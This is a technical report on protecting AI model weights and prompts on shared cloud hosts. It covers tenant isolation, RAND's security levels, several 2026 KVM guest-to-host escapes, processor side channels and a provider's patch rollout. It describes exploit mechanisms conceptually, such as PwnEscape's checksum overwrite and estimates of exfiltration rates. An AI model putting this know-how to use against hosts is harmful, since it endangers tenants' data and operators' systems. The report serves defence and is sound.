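# Securing the cloud hosts that run AI models: tenant isolation, key management and hypervisor security

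## What a cloud host holds, and who can reach it

A cloud host is a physical server and the software that controls it. A provider rents out the host's capacity over a network. Most AI models run on such hosts, and one host often runs work for several customers, called tenants. A program called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, or guests, and keeps them apart. Each guest works like a separate computer.

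Securing a host that runs AI models means protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model), the text that users send and receive, and the keys and passwords that guard both. Encryption provides much of this protection while data is stored on disk or sent over a network, but much less while the model is running, because ordinary processors can only do arithmetic on decrypted numbers. Every ordinary host that serves a model therefore holds the weights and prompts somewhere in readable form, and whoever controls the software around them can copy them.

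### From storage to the reply

The weights begin as large files in object storage, a service that keeps each item whole under an identifier and does little more than store and retrieve items. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls object storage the backbone of an AI data centre. The same store may hold training checkpoints, customers' fine-tuned variants and logs of past conversations. Providers usually encrypt these files on disk, but the storage service decrypts them for any caller with a valid credential, so a thief who has one doesn't need to break the encryption. The provider's control plane, the systems that create, move, configure and delete tenants' resources, governs who gets these credentials.

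When a host starts serving the model, it fetches the files and may keep a copy on its own drive to speed up the next start. The host's operating system or hypervisor controls that drive. Besides the weights, the drive can hold prompts in log files, crash reports and memory that the operating system has moved to disk. Whether any of this data is readable depends on who encrypts the drive and where the key is stored.

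The weights normally pass through main memory on the way to the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), attributes start-up delays of tens of seconds to minutes largely to moving weights across the network and across PCIe, the connection between a server's processor and its devices. Main memory is the most valuable target on this route for a thief because it can hold the weights, decrypted prompts, the private key for the user's connection, the disk encryption key, and the credential used to fetch the weights. The guest's operating system manages its own share of this memory, and the hypervisor manages all of it. NVIDIA acknowledges in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* that traditional computing leaves models and data in plaintext, exposed to system administrators.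 Confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts against the hypervisor, are the main attempt to prevent this exposure.

Accelerators have their own memory, which holds the model's weights for as long as the model is in service. The same memory holds the KV cache, the intermediate values that a language model keeps for the text it is processing so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token (a word or piece of a word). The cache for a long conversation can take up tens of gigabytes, according to Noor and colleagues, and it can leak information about the prompt. The accelerator's driver and the serving engine (the program that schedules users' requests) control this memory.

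The answer then travels back through main memory to a gateway, which checks who is calling, limits how often they call and counts tokens for billing. Operators often log requests and answers here for auditing. This is sensible, but it also sends a readable copy of the conversation back to storage, where it may remain for months after the session ends.

### One terabyte and 32 bytes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 TB of weights. Accelerators increasingly support this precision. An accelerator with 80 GB of memory can hold only 8% of the weights, so the model needs at least 13 accelerators, and a leak from one exposes only part of the model.

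A data key encrypts the model file, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. A wrapping key is typically 32 bytes long, about 31 billion times smaller than the model, so it fits in one network packet, one line of a log or one photograph of a screen.

Because model weights are large, a defender can slow their theft by capping outgoing traffic. At 10 gigabits per second, 1 TB of weights can be copied out in a little over 13 minutes, too fast for most human responses. But a text service does not need that much outgoing capacity. A reply of 1,000 tokens is roughly 4 kB, so a million replies a day come to 4 GB. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at twice that, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs 250 days to move the weights, or perhaps half as long after rounding them to four bits each, which loses some quality. The cap works only if it covers every route out, including backups and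 maintenance connections.

Some experts told RAND (2024), a US research organisation, that output caps are an incredibly useful tool, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The caps do not protect keys, and they do little to protect users' text. Ten thousand prompts of 12 kB each come to 120 MB, which could be sent out within an hour under the cap in the example. Small secrets need a different defence, such as a device that uses a key on request and never releases it. A thief who steals a wrapping key also needs the wrapped data key and the encrypted file, though backups and old disks may hold less well-protected copies of both.

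### What separates one customer from another

Customers rent this machinery in several forms, and the boundary between them moves accordingly.

With bare metal, a customer has the whole server and runs its own operating system on it. No other customer's code runs there at the same time, so the remaining risks are the network and whatever the last tenant left behind. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for operators of shared clusters, rates this as the best isolation for a single machine, and the most expensive. Part of the expense is cleaning the server between tenants. The operator has to wipe memory, erase local drives and return the firmware of every device to a known good state, since reinstalling the operating system doesn't reset firmware.

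A virtual machine with passthrough GPUs, which gives one virtual machine direct use of whole physical GPUs, is cheaper. The hypervisor separates customers with help from the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device may read or write. NVIDIA expects virtual machines to fit most needs, but advises operators to give each physical machine to a single tenant where they can, because sharing a machine between tenants is "inherently less secure".

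Containers, which are lighter still, package a program with its own view of files and processes. All ordinary containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them. NVIDIA's rules require a virtual machine that runs containers to belong to exactly one tenant. The containers then separate that tenant's jobs from each other, while the hypervisor separates tenants.

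Users of a shared model endpoint send requests to a model that other customers are using at the same time, without renting a machine. The serving engine processes those requests in common batches, in the same accelerator memory, and only that program's bookkeeping separates one customer from another. It may also reuse cached work when two prompts begin the same way. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies of model services, treat this sharing as a separate trust boundary because batching and cache reuse let one tenant's requests change how quickly another's come back. An attacker can use these timing differences to infer other people's prompts.

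These forms can be layered. An AI company might rent whole servers, run containers on them and sell a shared endpoint on top. Its weights then have bare-metal isolation from the cloud's other customers, but only the serving engine keeps its users' prompts apart.

### Five attackers

Attackers differ most usefully in where they start.

- A neighbouring tenant has an ordinary paid account and runs code on the same host, or sends requests to the same endpoint. To get further, this attacker needs a guest-to-host escape, in which code inside a virtual machine takes control of the host or reads its memory, or a side channel, which is a leak through timing or shared hardware state.
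- An outsider on the network can reach the public addresses of the service and may be able to watch or divert its traffic. Encryption hides the words but not everything about them: Zhou and colleagues cite work that recovered responses from the lengths of encrypted packets.
- An operator, or someone with an operator's stolen credentials, can already reach hosts, storage or the control plane. This attacker may need no software flaw whatever, since copying a disk or moving a virtual machine is part of the work.
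- A compromised host is one whose hypervisor or operating system the attacker already controls. From there the attacker can read the memory of every ordinary guest. Most often this is a neighbour or an outsider who has succeeded at something else.
- A person with physical access can pull drives, attach equipment to debugging ports or try to read the memory chips directly.

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on AI systems, instead rank four levels of access, with remote users at the bottom and physical access at the top. They put a dishonest cloud administrator and a user who has exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights at the same level because both end up with the same powers. It seems better to treat the two separately when choosing defences, because a patch that stops the exploit does not stop the administrator. The ranking is also doubtful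 for a cloud, where one stolen operator credential might reach thousands of hosts, while someone standing at a rack reaches only that rack. Zhou and colleagues decline to rank their six classes of attacker by strength.

### Who has to stop them

Security duties depend on who controls which software. The provider is responsible for the building, the hardware and its firmware, the hypervisor, the control plane and cleaning machines between tenants. A customer who rents a virtual machine is responsible for everything inside it, including guest operating system updates and container images, and for deciding who can access the account and what to log. On bare metal, the customer is also responsible for the server's operating system. Users of a shared endpoint control very little beyond what they put in the prompt and what they do with the answer.

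AI hosting complicates this because there are often three parties. The model's owner fears that the infrastructure provider will copy the weights, the provider has to guard against malicious code from any tenant, and the data's owner has reason to distrust both the model's owner and the provider. NVIDIA describes this mutual distrust in order to sell hardware that addresses it, so its promises call for some caution. But it openly acknowledges that its design for confidential containers does not cover flaws in the application, connections between applications, or a provider that switches the workload off.

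A customer cannot fix the problem alone, either. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences and found that none of the cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider work without the provider's cooperation. Customers can, however, choose a provider that offers such protection, and can sometimes verify it.

### RAND's security levels and what came after

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report in which RAND collected those opinions on output limits. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-in. The experts scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. The report generally assigned a defence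 against an attack to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers scored above 1 on that attack. By these scores, eight of the 38 attacks were infeasible for the three weaker classes and feasible for state-level ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that matter most for hosts |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control; best-effort encryption of weights; a cloud provider's standard protections |
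| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All keys in a key management system; weights only on servers; encrypted transfer |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; several people to approve sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware |

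The levels are structured expert opinion, not results from tests of real systems. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

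The report has two gaps for shared hosts. It covers only theft of weights, leaving out users' prompts and tampering with the model, and it addresses the AI company rather than the cloud provider that runs the hosts.

Later work has widened the framework. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also from RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the method to the techniques behind models, with 44 attack vectors and five "insight security levels". They rename the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, without changing their substance. They think an organisation could reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes matching levels of protection against tampering, such as a hidden backdoor in the model.

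Others are trying to turn the levels into standards. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 work, calls for a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government working to write a roadmap and a standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven baseline until a dedicated standard exists. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) listed talks on an SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres.

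The official US work is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, open for comment until 25 September 2026, is meant as groundwork for a guideline. It starts with the systems, whereas RAND started with the attacker. It lists container and virtual machine breakouts, side channels and hypervisor flaws among the threats to shared hardware. A separate effort covers buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff.

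## How the hypervisor separates virtual machines, and how guests have escaped

The hypervisor keeps guests apart mainly by controlling which memory each one can reach. The processor enforces that control in hardware, so a guest's code runs at close to full speed, most of the time without the hypervisor intervening. But guests also need networks, disks and a way for devices to signal the processor, and the host has to run software to provide these. The escapes that researchers published in 2026 all exploited that software.

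### Two address translations

An operating system gives each program its own virtual addresses and keeps a page table, which records where each page (usually a block of 4,096 bytes) sits in physical memory. Inside a virtual machine, the hypervisor provides this "physical" memory. It keeps another table for each guest, which translates the guest's physical pages into pages of the host's actual memory.

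Suppose that guests A and B run identical software, and that a program in each of them reads its virtual page 5.

| Step | Guest A | Guest B | Who controls the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest virtual page | 5 | 5 | |
| Guest physical page | 12 | 12 | The guest's operating system |
| Host physical page | 900 | 4,731 | The hypervisor |

The two guests use the same numbers throughout but never touch the same memory. A's operating system can change its own table in any way. For example, it could point virtual page 5 at page 4,731 to try to read B's data. But the processor treats 4,731 as one of A's guest physical pages and looks it up in the hypervisor's table for A. That lookup leads either to another of A's pages or nowhere, so A cannot specify an address in B's memory.

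Modern processors do both translations in hardware, a feature called nested paging, but this can require many memory reads. A page table is a tree, commonly four levels deep, and each level of the guest's tree sits at a guest physical address. To read one guest entry, the processor makes four lookups in the hypervisor's tree and then reads the entry itself, so the guest's four levels take 20 reads. Translating the final address takes four more, for 24 in all. Processors cache recent translations, which keeps the overhead below 5% for many guests, but *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Research proposal for doing without the hypervisor, cites measurements of overhead up to 30% of processor time on memory-intensive work.

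### Exits, devices and the IOMMU

Some guest operations require the hypervisor. When a guest uses an address that the hypervisor's table doesn't cover, or writes to what looks like a device's control register, the processor stops the guest, saves its state and switches to the hypervisor. This switch is called an exit. The hypervisor handles the cause and resumes the guest, which usually can't detect the interruption.

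On Linux hosts, the hypervisor has two parts. KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) is part of the host's kernel and manages the memory tables and the exits that must be handled quickly. An ordinary program called the virtual machine monitor does the rest, and each guest has its own running copy. QEMU, the general-purpose monitor, can emulate many kinds of hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon built to run large numbers of small virtual machines, gives each guest only a few devices.

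An emulated device is software that imitates hardware. When the guest writes to an emulated network card, the write causes an exit, and the monitor simulates what a real card would have done. Virtio, a more efficient convention, drops most of this imitation. The guest puts packets or disk requests in a queue in memory that it shares with the host, and the host collects them.

A passthrough device such as a GPU reads and writes main memory directly, bypassing the processor's page tables. If guest A tells its GPU to put a result in physical page 12, a GPU without translation would write to host page 12, which might belong to the host's kernel or to another customer. The IOMMU sits between the device and memory and translates the device's requests, so the result goes to host page 900, which is assigned to guest A. Once the hypervisor has set up this mapping, the guest and the device communicate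 directly, and the host runs much less code on the guest's behalf. The isolation then depends on the IOMMU's settings and the device's firmware.

All of this leaves three bodies of host code that a guest can feed with input of its choosing:

- KVM itself, including its memory tables, its emulated interrupt controllers and its support for virtual machines inside virtual machines. An attacker who exploits a flaw here gets the privileges of the host's kernel, which can read every ordinary guest.
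- The monitor, with its emulated devices. A flaw here gives the attacker only the privileges of that one process, at least to begin with.
- The rest of the host's kernel, such as the network code that forwards a guest's packets.

The security company STAR Labs won the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin with a hypervisor escape. In *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), the company says it considered attacking device emulation, the host's side of virtio, or nested virtualization, and picked device emulation because it takes in the most attacker-controlled input for its size. The best-known KVM escapes of 2026 went through the kernel instead.

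### Three escapes through KVM

Hyunwoo Kim, an independent security researcher, disclosed three of them within a few months, all use-after-free flaws. In this kind of flaw, the kernel frees memory while other kernel code still holds a pointer to it. An attacker who gets suitable data into the freed memory can make the kernel act on that data as if it were the kernel's own record.

| Flaw | Component | Preconditions | What the public code does | What Kim claims beyond that |
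|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | Emulated interrupt controller on Arm processors | Kernel privileges inside the guest | Runs code in the host's kernel, on an emulated host | A version for real attacks exists; he has not released it |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Shadow page tables on Intel and AMD processors | Kernel privileges inside the guest; nested virtualization | Crashes the host | Full control of the host |
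| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | Reclaiming of shadow pages on Intel and AMD processors | Kernel privileges inside the guest; nested virtualization; on Intel, a further paging condition | Runs code in the host's kernel, on an emulated AMD host | Adapting it to a real cloud is not difficult |

Anyone who rents a virtual machine normally has kernel privileges inside it from the start. Needing those privileges to escape is an obstacle only to an attacker who has broken into someone else's guest as an ordinary user and would need another flaw to become its administrator.

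ITScape concerns interrupts, the signals devices use to get a processor's attention. KVM emulates the Arm component that routes these signals inside the kernel, for speed. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-46316*, the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, a guest can create a race between two operations on the same interrupt and win it without relying on lucky timing on the host. The kernel then frees the interrupt's record while a table still refers to it.

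Kim explains in *ITScape* that his published code runs on an Arm server emulated in software, and that a test program on that server creates the guest and does some of the preparation from the host's side. When the attack works, the host's kernel creates a file with administrator privileges. So the flaw leads to control of the host, but the code doesn't show a customer gaining that control from inside a rented virtual machine. Kim says that someone who knows a cloud's software would find the remaining work "not difficult", although it includes adjusting the attack to the exact kernel and its timing. He also says that a finished version exists, but his word is the only evidence for it.

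Januscape and Zapscape are both in an older part of KVM. Before processors could make two translations, hypervisors combined them in advance in a shadow page table, which in the example above would map A's virtual page 5 directly to host page 900. The hypervisor had to update the shadow table whenever the guest changed its own table. This takes a lot of intricate bookkeeping, which hardware support has made unnecessary for ordinary guests.

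KVM still needs shadow page tables for nested virtualization, where a customer runs a hypervisor inside a rented virtual machine. An address in the innermost guest must be translated through three tables: the inner guest's, the customer's hypervisor's and the host's. The processor can do only two translations, so KVM merges the last two tables into one shadow table. A security director quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* says the flaw went unnoticed for so long because nested virtualization is optional, most installations never run the code, and hardly anyone had reviewed it.

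*Januscape* (Kim, 2026) reports that a guest can use the flaw to corrupt the host's shadow pages on both Intel and AMD processors, and that this threatens clouds such as Google's and Amazon's. The code Kim released only crashes the host, but that would still take down every other customer's machine on the server. The evidence that the flaw can do more than crash the host is stronger than it is for ITScape, because Kim used Januscape successfully in kvmCTF, a competition in which Google pays for working attacks on KVM. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* puts his reward at $250,000. However, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* says only that the flaw could "potentially" let an attacker run code on the host.

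The Zapscape flaw, which dates from 2020, is in the same code but has a different cause. When the kernel runs short of shadow pages, it reclaims old ones along with everything beneath them, and it could free a page that was still in use as the root of another tree. Kim's *Zapscape* presents a complete attack this time, from guest to host kernel, again on an emulated machine. On Intel hosts, the attack works only if the provider offers guests both four-level and five-level page tables, so some Intel fleets are not exposed to it.

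Flaws like these keep appearing. In March, the security mailing list Openwall (2026) published a report, with an Amazon address on it, of another fault in the shadow page tables, including evidence of host crashes and corrupted kernel memory. By the time Januscape came out, The Hacker News (2026) had counted two use-after-free flaws in this legacy code within two months, and Zapscape followed. Kim expects more and advises operators to set up a patching routine that they can keep up indefinitely.

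### PwnEscape, by the numbers

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) is a flaw in the network code of the host's kernel. Exploiting it requires neither nested virtualization nor a flaw in KVM. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found it after Vercel, a cloud hosting company, offered prizes totalling $1 million to anyone who could break out of Sandbox, its service for running untrusted code.

Every network packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. Computing it takes time, so a guest may leave it blank and attach a note for the host, giving the part of the packet to add up and the place to write the result. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* describes how an attacker can abuse the note:

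1. The guest sends a packet of 28 bytes. The first 20 are the header, which includes a field stating the header's own length.
2. The host's kernel checks the header and finds it valid.
3. The kernel computes the checksum and writes it where the note says, which is on top of the length field. The header now claims to be 60 bytes long.
4. The kernel's code for splitting packets copies the header into an outgoing packet. It doesn't repeat the check, so it copies 60 bytes from a buffer that holds only 28.

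The difference, 60 − 28 = 32 bytes, comes from neighbouring host memory and leaves in a packet addressed to the attacker. The maximum header length is 15 × 4 = 60 bytes because the length field has four bits and counts in units of four bytes. In an ordinary header the field is 5, which means 20 bytes.

A typical wrapping key is also 32 bytes long, but the attacker can't choose what to read, because the leak returns whatever sits beside the packet's buffer. The attacker can repeat the leak, and at an assumed 10,000 packets a second, it would yield 320 kB a second to search for keys, passwords and fragments of other customers' traffic. Leaking 1 TB of weights at that rate would take 36 days even if they appeared in order, which they wouldn't. In this form, the flaw threatens secrets and prompts far more than weights.

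In the laboratory, Yibelo's team also managed selected writes of 64 bytes by steering how the host's kernel allocated memory. With the ability to both read and write, they could take over the host. According to iTnews, an Australian technology publication, the attack searched the host's memory for the Firecracker process running the guest and altered the saved state of one of its threads. When the guest next caused an exit, Firecracker ran a function the attackers had chosen.

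Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory on its production infrastructure, but that the full takeover happened only on the researchers' own machines. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction. The laboratory tests also crashed a server along with the guests on it. Nobody has publicly established a malicious use.

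Yibelo says in *PwnEscape* that the escape also works in many other hypervisor environments, and stresses that Vercel had hardened its sandbox beyond the industry's norm. But his Firecracker demonstration had an easier target than a careful operator would present, because he ran Firecracker directly as root, the administrator account with full privileges, without its jailer. The jailer is a companion program that starts Firecracker under an unprivileged account, gives it a private view of files and processes, and restricts which requests it may make to the kernel. With the jailer in place, the chosen function would have run under those restrictions.

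The jailer blocks the published attack at its last step, so a determined attacker would have to find another way to finish. It is unclear how much that would have helped, because the host's kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, and an attacker who can write to kernel memory may be able to remove them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected. Vercel's Sandbox runs on EC2 servers, but Cybernews explains that Vercel rents them as bare metal and runs KVM and Firecracker on them itself. The vulnerable kernel was therefore Vercel's, and bare-metal customers are responsible for securing that layer.

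Sources disagree on whether an attacker needs privileges inside the guest. Cybernews says none are needed, and the Linux kernel's vulnerability team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE assumed that an attacker needs some privileges, and scored it 8.8. The distinction doesn't matter for a malicious customer, who already has root access to the guest. It matters more for a sandbox that confines a program to an ordinary account, as an operator might do with code written by an AI agent.

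Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* traces the flaw to a Linux version from 2008. Reviewers missed it for eighteen years. Yibelo's team then found it in three days by directing an automated system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model usage cost less than $700. A security engineer at Perplexity, an AI search company, reported rediscovering the flaw in under two hours after seeing only a screenshot of the bounty, using an AI assistant and the hint "VirtIO". Operators can therefore take less assurance from code that has run for many years without incident, because its flaws may have gone unnoticed only because the code was too tedious to read.

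### Leaks through the processor itself

A guest can sometimes read host memory even when the host's software works as intended. To save time, processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it accessed stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out what that data was by timing later reads.

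In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated such an attack on KVM and named it VMScape. Processors record a program's past jumps to predict the next ones, and the affected models did not fully separate the guest's record from that of the monitor on the host. A guest could therefore train the predictor so that QEMU briefly ran instructions that exposed its own memory when it took over after an exit. On AMD's Zen 4 processors, the researchers read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second. They located and extracted a disk encryption key in about 13 minutes. Linux developers then changed the kernel to clear the predictor before returning control to the monitor.

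At that rate, an attacker who knows where a 32-byte key is stored can read it in one second, but reading a terabyte of weights would take about 990 years.

VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed in the same year that combining old weaknesses could defeat the defences against each. The group called the project Rain and the attack L1TF Reloaded, after L1TF, a flaw in Intel processors that became public in 2018. If a guest marks an entry in its page table as absent, a processor with the original flaw may still speculatively use the address in that entry, without translating it through the hypervisor's table. Guest A's trick of writing down page 4,731 would then work, provided that B's data was in the core's fastest cache at that moment.

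Providers had responded to the 2018 flaw by emptying that cache at certain points and keeping different customers off the same core. Rain bypassed both measures. An attacker's virtual machine still shares a core with the host's own software, and VUSec found code in that software that a guest could cause to speculatively load an address of the guest's choice. This put the victim's data in the cache in time for the guest to read it through the 2018 flaw. On Google's cloud, the group extracted the private key of a web server running in another virtual machine. On Amazon's cloud, it read some of the host's data but none from other guests. Google paid the group a bounty, and AWS said customers' guest data was not at risk because it keeps that data out of the hypervisor's reach.

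These attacks are slow and depend on the processor model, but they leave few traces and are unlikely to end. Zhou, Shan and colleagues argue that processor cores have become too complex internally for anyone to reason reliably about their boundaries. They cite Intel's position that side channels "can't be eliminated" and that it will supply mitigations as people discover new ones.

### How the defences hold up

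The oldest advice is to emulate fewer devices, and it works against flaws in the monitor. In April 2026 AWS published *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), which describes a flaw in an optional method Firecracker uses to connect devices to a guest. A guest's administrator could use the flaw to crash the monitor or, under further conditions, run code on the host. Anyone who had left the method off was safe. But a small monitor can't protect the kernel beneath it. PwnEscape got in without touching Firecracker's device code, and Kim points out that the flaws he describes also threaten large clouds that have replaced QEMU with their own software, because they still rely on KVM.

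Confining the monitor with something like the jailer protects against a similar range of attacks. It would contain an attacker who exploited the April flaw, but not one who used ITScape, Januscape or Zapscape, because those give the attacker kernel privileges. Confinement takes little effort, however, and there seems to be no good reason to run a monitor for untrusted guests without it.

Some providers go further and move input and output off the host's main processors. In Amazon's Nitro design, separate cards with their own processors handle networking, storage and management, and appear to each guest as devices. The hypervisor on the main processors does little more than divide up memory and processor cores. Microsoft's Azure uses comparable hardware for networking. When separate hardware handles networking, the host's Linux network code doesn't process a guest's packets, so a guest can't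 send it misleading information about a checksum.

That probably explains why PwnEscape didn't affect EC2. It is a weaker explanation for Lambda and Fargate, since Amazon developed Firecracker for services of that kind. Some other difference in configuration may have protected them. The cards still require trust, because their firmware handles every tenant's traffic and outsiders have far fewer opportunities to examine it than they have with Linux. The remaining hypervisor also manages memory and interrupts, the two areas where Kim found his flaws.

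Rain is the best test so far of keeping secrets out of the hypervisor's address space. By default, a Linux kernel maps all of the host's memory, including guests' memory, into its own address space. If the provider removes guests' pages from that map, a speculative read by the host can't expose their data. Rain's different results on Amazon's and Google's clouds suggest that this matters a good deal in practice. The defence doesn't protect the kernel's own working data, which has to stay mapped, including the buffers next to PwnEscape's packets. An attacker who gains full control of the kernel can also map the guests' pages again.

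Januscape and Zapscape both require nested virtualization, so switching it off blocks them, and Red Hat recommends doing so as a stopgap for Januscape. It doesn't help with ITScape or PwnEscape. Some customers need nested virtualization to run their own virtual machines inside rented ones, for instance to sandbox code, but they can rent bare metal instead, as Vercel does. Hosts that only serve models have little use for the feature, and leaving it on exposes some of KVM's most bug-prone code.

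A dedicated host is the most dependable protection against other tenants, because a customer who escapes a virtual machine there finds only their own data and whatever the provider keeps on the machine. The extra cost of renting a whole server is smaller for large models, because a customer who needs every GPU in a server occupies most of it anyway. But the smaller machines around the model fit easily on shared hosts. These include gateways that handle every prompt and sandboxes designed to run agents' untrusted code.

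Cloud providers can also limit what guests share without giving each one a whole machine. Amazon reserves whole processor cores for each guest on its current machine types, except for cheap "burstable" ones meant for mostly idle work. This closes many side channels between guests, but Rain shows that a gap remains because the guest and the hypervisor still take turns on the same core. The core slicing proposal would remove the hypervisor from customers' cores and use simple hardware to restrict each customer to fixed cores, memory and devices. It has a working prototype on RISC-V, an open processor design, but the version for the x86 processors common in clouds lacked the security hardware and tested only performance. Even a complete version would not stop leaks between cores.

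## Patching the hypervisor while customers' models run

A hypervisor fix does not protect a host until the host is running it, and a new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart. The provider therefore has to interrupt customers' work on every affected machine or move that work elsewhere first, and both are harder when the machine has GPUs.

### From private report to restarted host

Januscape, the flaw in KVM's shadow page tables, was disclosed and patched in the usual sequence. Kim reported it privately through Google's kvmCTF, and the people who knew about it observed an embargo, agreeing to publish nothing before a set date. According to Claranet's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* (2026), kernel developers added the fix to the main version of Linux on 19 June. They then backported it (adapted it to the older kernels that most servers run) and released the patched kernels on 4 July.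 The embargo ended on 6 July, when Kim published code that crashes a host.

The embargo kept the explanation secret, but Linux developers work in public, so anyone could read the fix for 17 days before the announcement. Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026) puts the change at one added line. OtterSec's *OtterRoot* (2024) describes an earlier case in which a researcher watched changes to bug-prone parts of the kernel, recognised one as a security fix, and wrote an attack that worked on many different kernel builds. Until the fix reached users' machines, the attack was nearly as useful as one based on a secret flaw.

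Most operators wait for their Linux distribution to package a fix. By 10 July, Debian had fixed Januscape in its newer releases but not in two older ones, SUSE was still testing most of its updates, and AlmaLinux, Rocky Linux and Oracle Linux depended on Red Hat to release a fix first. Ubuntu published advice on temporary protection on 11 July in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026). Talos Linux had no patched image on the day of disclosure, so its users could only switch off nested virtualization. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) notes that even this was not possible in some setups.

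OVHcloud, a French provider with tens of thousands of hosts and about a million virtual machines, received the alert on 7 July and had its own backport ready that evening (Levrard, 2026, *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*). In its engineers' tests, the public exploit code crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes and failed to crash a patched one. OVHcloud then decided to install the new kernel across the fleet before the restarts reached each region, so that any host an attacker crashed in the meantime would come back up with the fix.

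The restarts began in Sydney, which has few hosts and where night falls during European working hours. Teams then worked around the clock, region by region, and finished on day 11. They paused a wave of restarts if more than 15 hosts were down at once in a large region, or more than five elsewhere, so that technicians could catch up. On the first night, 20 to 30 of about 6,000 hosts failed to come back up on their own, with faults such as bad memory modules and wrong firmware settings. Forced restarts probably also corrupted data on several virtual machines by interrupting disk writes, so OVHcloud began giving guests 60 seconds to shut down.

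The last step is to check that the fix is running. An installed package has no effect until the host restarts, so Claranet tells operators to check the running kernel. ITLDC's *CVE-2026-99999* warns that the version number may mislead, because distributions often backport a fix without moving to the newer version. Developers had fixed a related flaw in the same code in May, but a host with only that fix was still vulnerable to Januscape. Running the public attack doesn't prove that a host is fixed either, since it tests only for a crash.

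### What a tenant can find out

A tenant can't patch a flaw in the host's Linux kernel and usually can't check whether the provider has patched it. Updating a guest changes only the guest's own kernel, and looking up the kernel version from inside the guest returns only that kernel's version. Trying out the attack could crash other tenants' machines on the same host. Attestation reports, the signed hardware statements used with confidential virtual machines, can include firmware versions but don't normally cover the host's kernel.

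Customers then have to rely on what the provider tells them, and providers have reasons to say little during a rollout. OVHcloud at first decided against a public status page because it would have shown the order of deployment. Levrard argues that telling customers more would have led some of them to "test" the public attack. Some customers who should have received a private notice never did, and found out when their machines restarted.

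A provider can reasonably stay silent while hosts are still exposed. Once the rollout is finished, that reason no longer applies, and the provider could publish the date the last host in each region restarted. A customer with valuable weights could reasonably ask for this in the contract.

### Four ways to change a running host

| Method | What it can change | What it interrupts | With passthrough GPUs |
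|---|---|---|---|
| Live patching | Selected functions in the running kernel | Almost nothing | Works |
| Live migration, then reboot | The whole host, including firmware | Slower guests during the copy, then a short pause | Usually unavailable |
| Replacing the hypervisor under paused guests | Host kernel and monitor, but not most firmware | A pause, ideally of seconds | Requires the device to keep its state |
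| Scheduled shutdown | The whole host, including firmware | All work on the host | Works |

**Live patching** loads a corrected function and redirects calls from the old one to it. The kernel switches each task over once it isn't partway through the old function. This suits a small correction like Januscape's. Live patching is much harder if the fix changes the layout of data already in the kernel's memory, and it can't repair anything an attacker has already corrupted.

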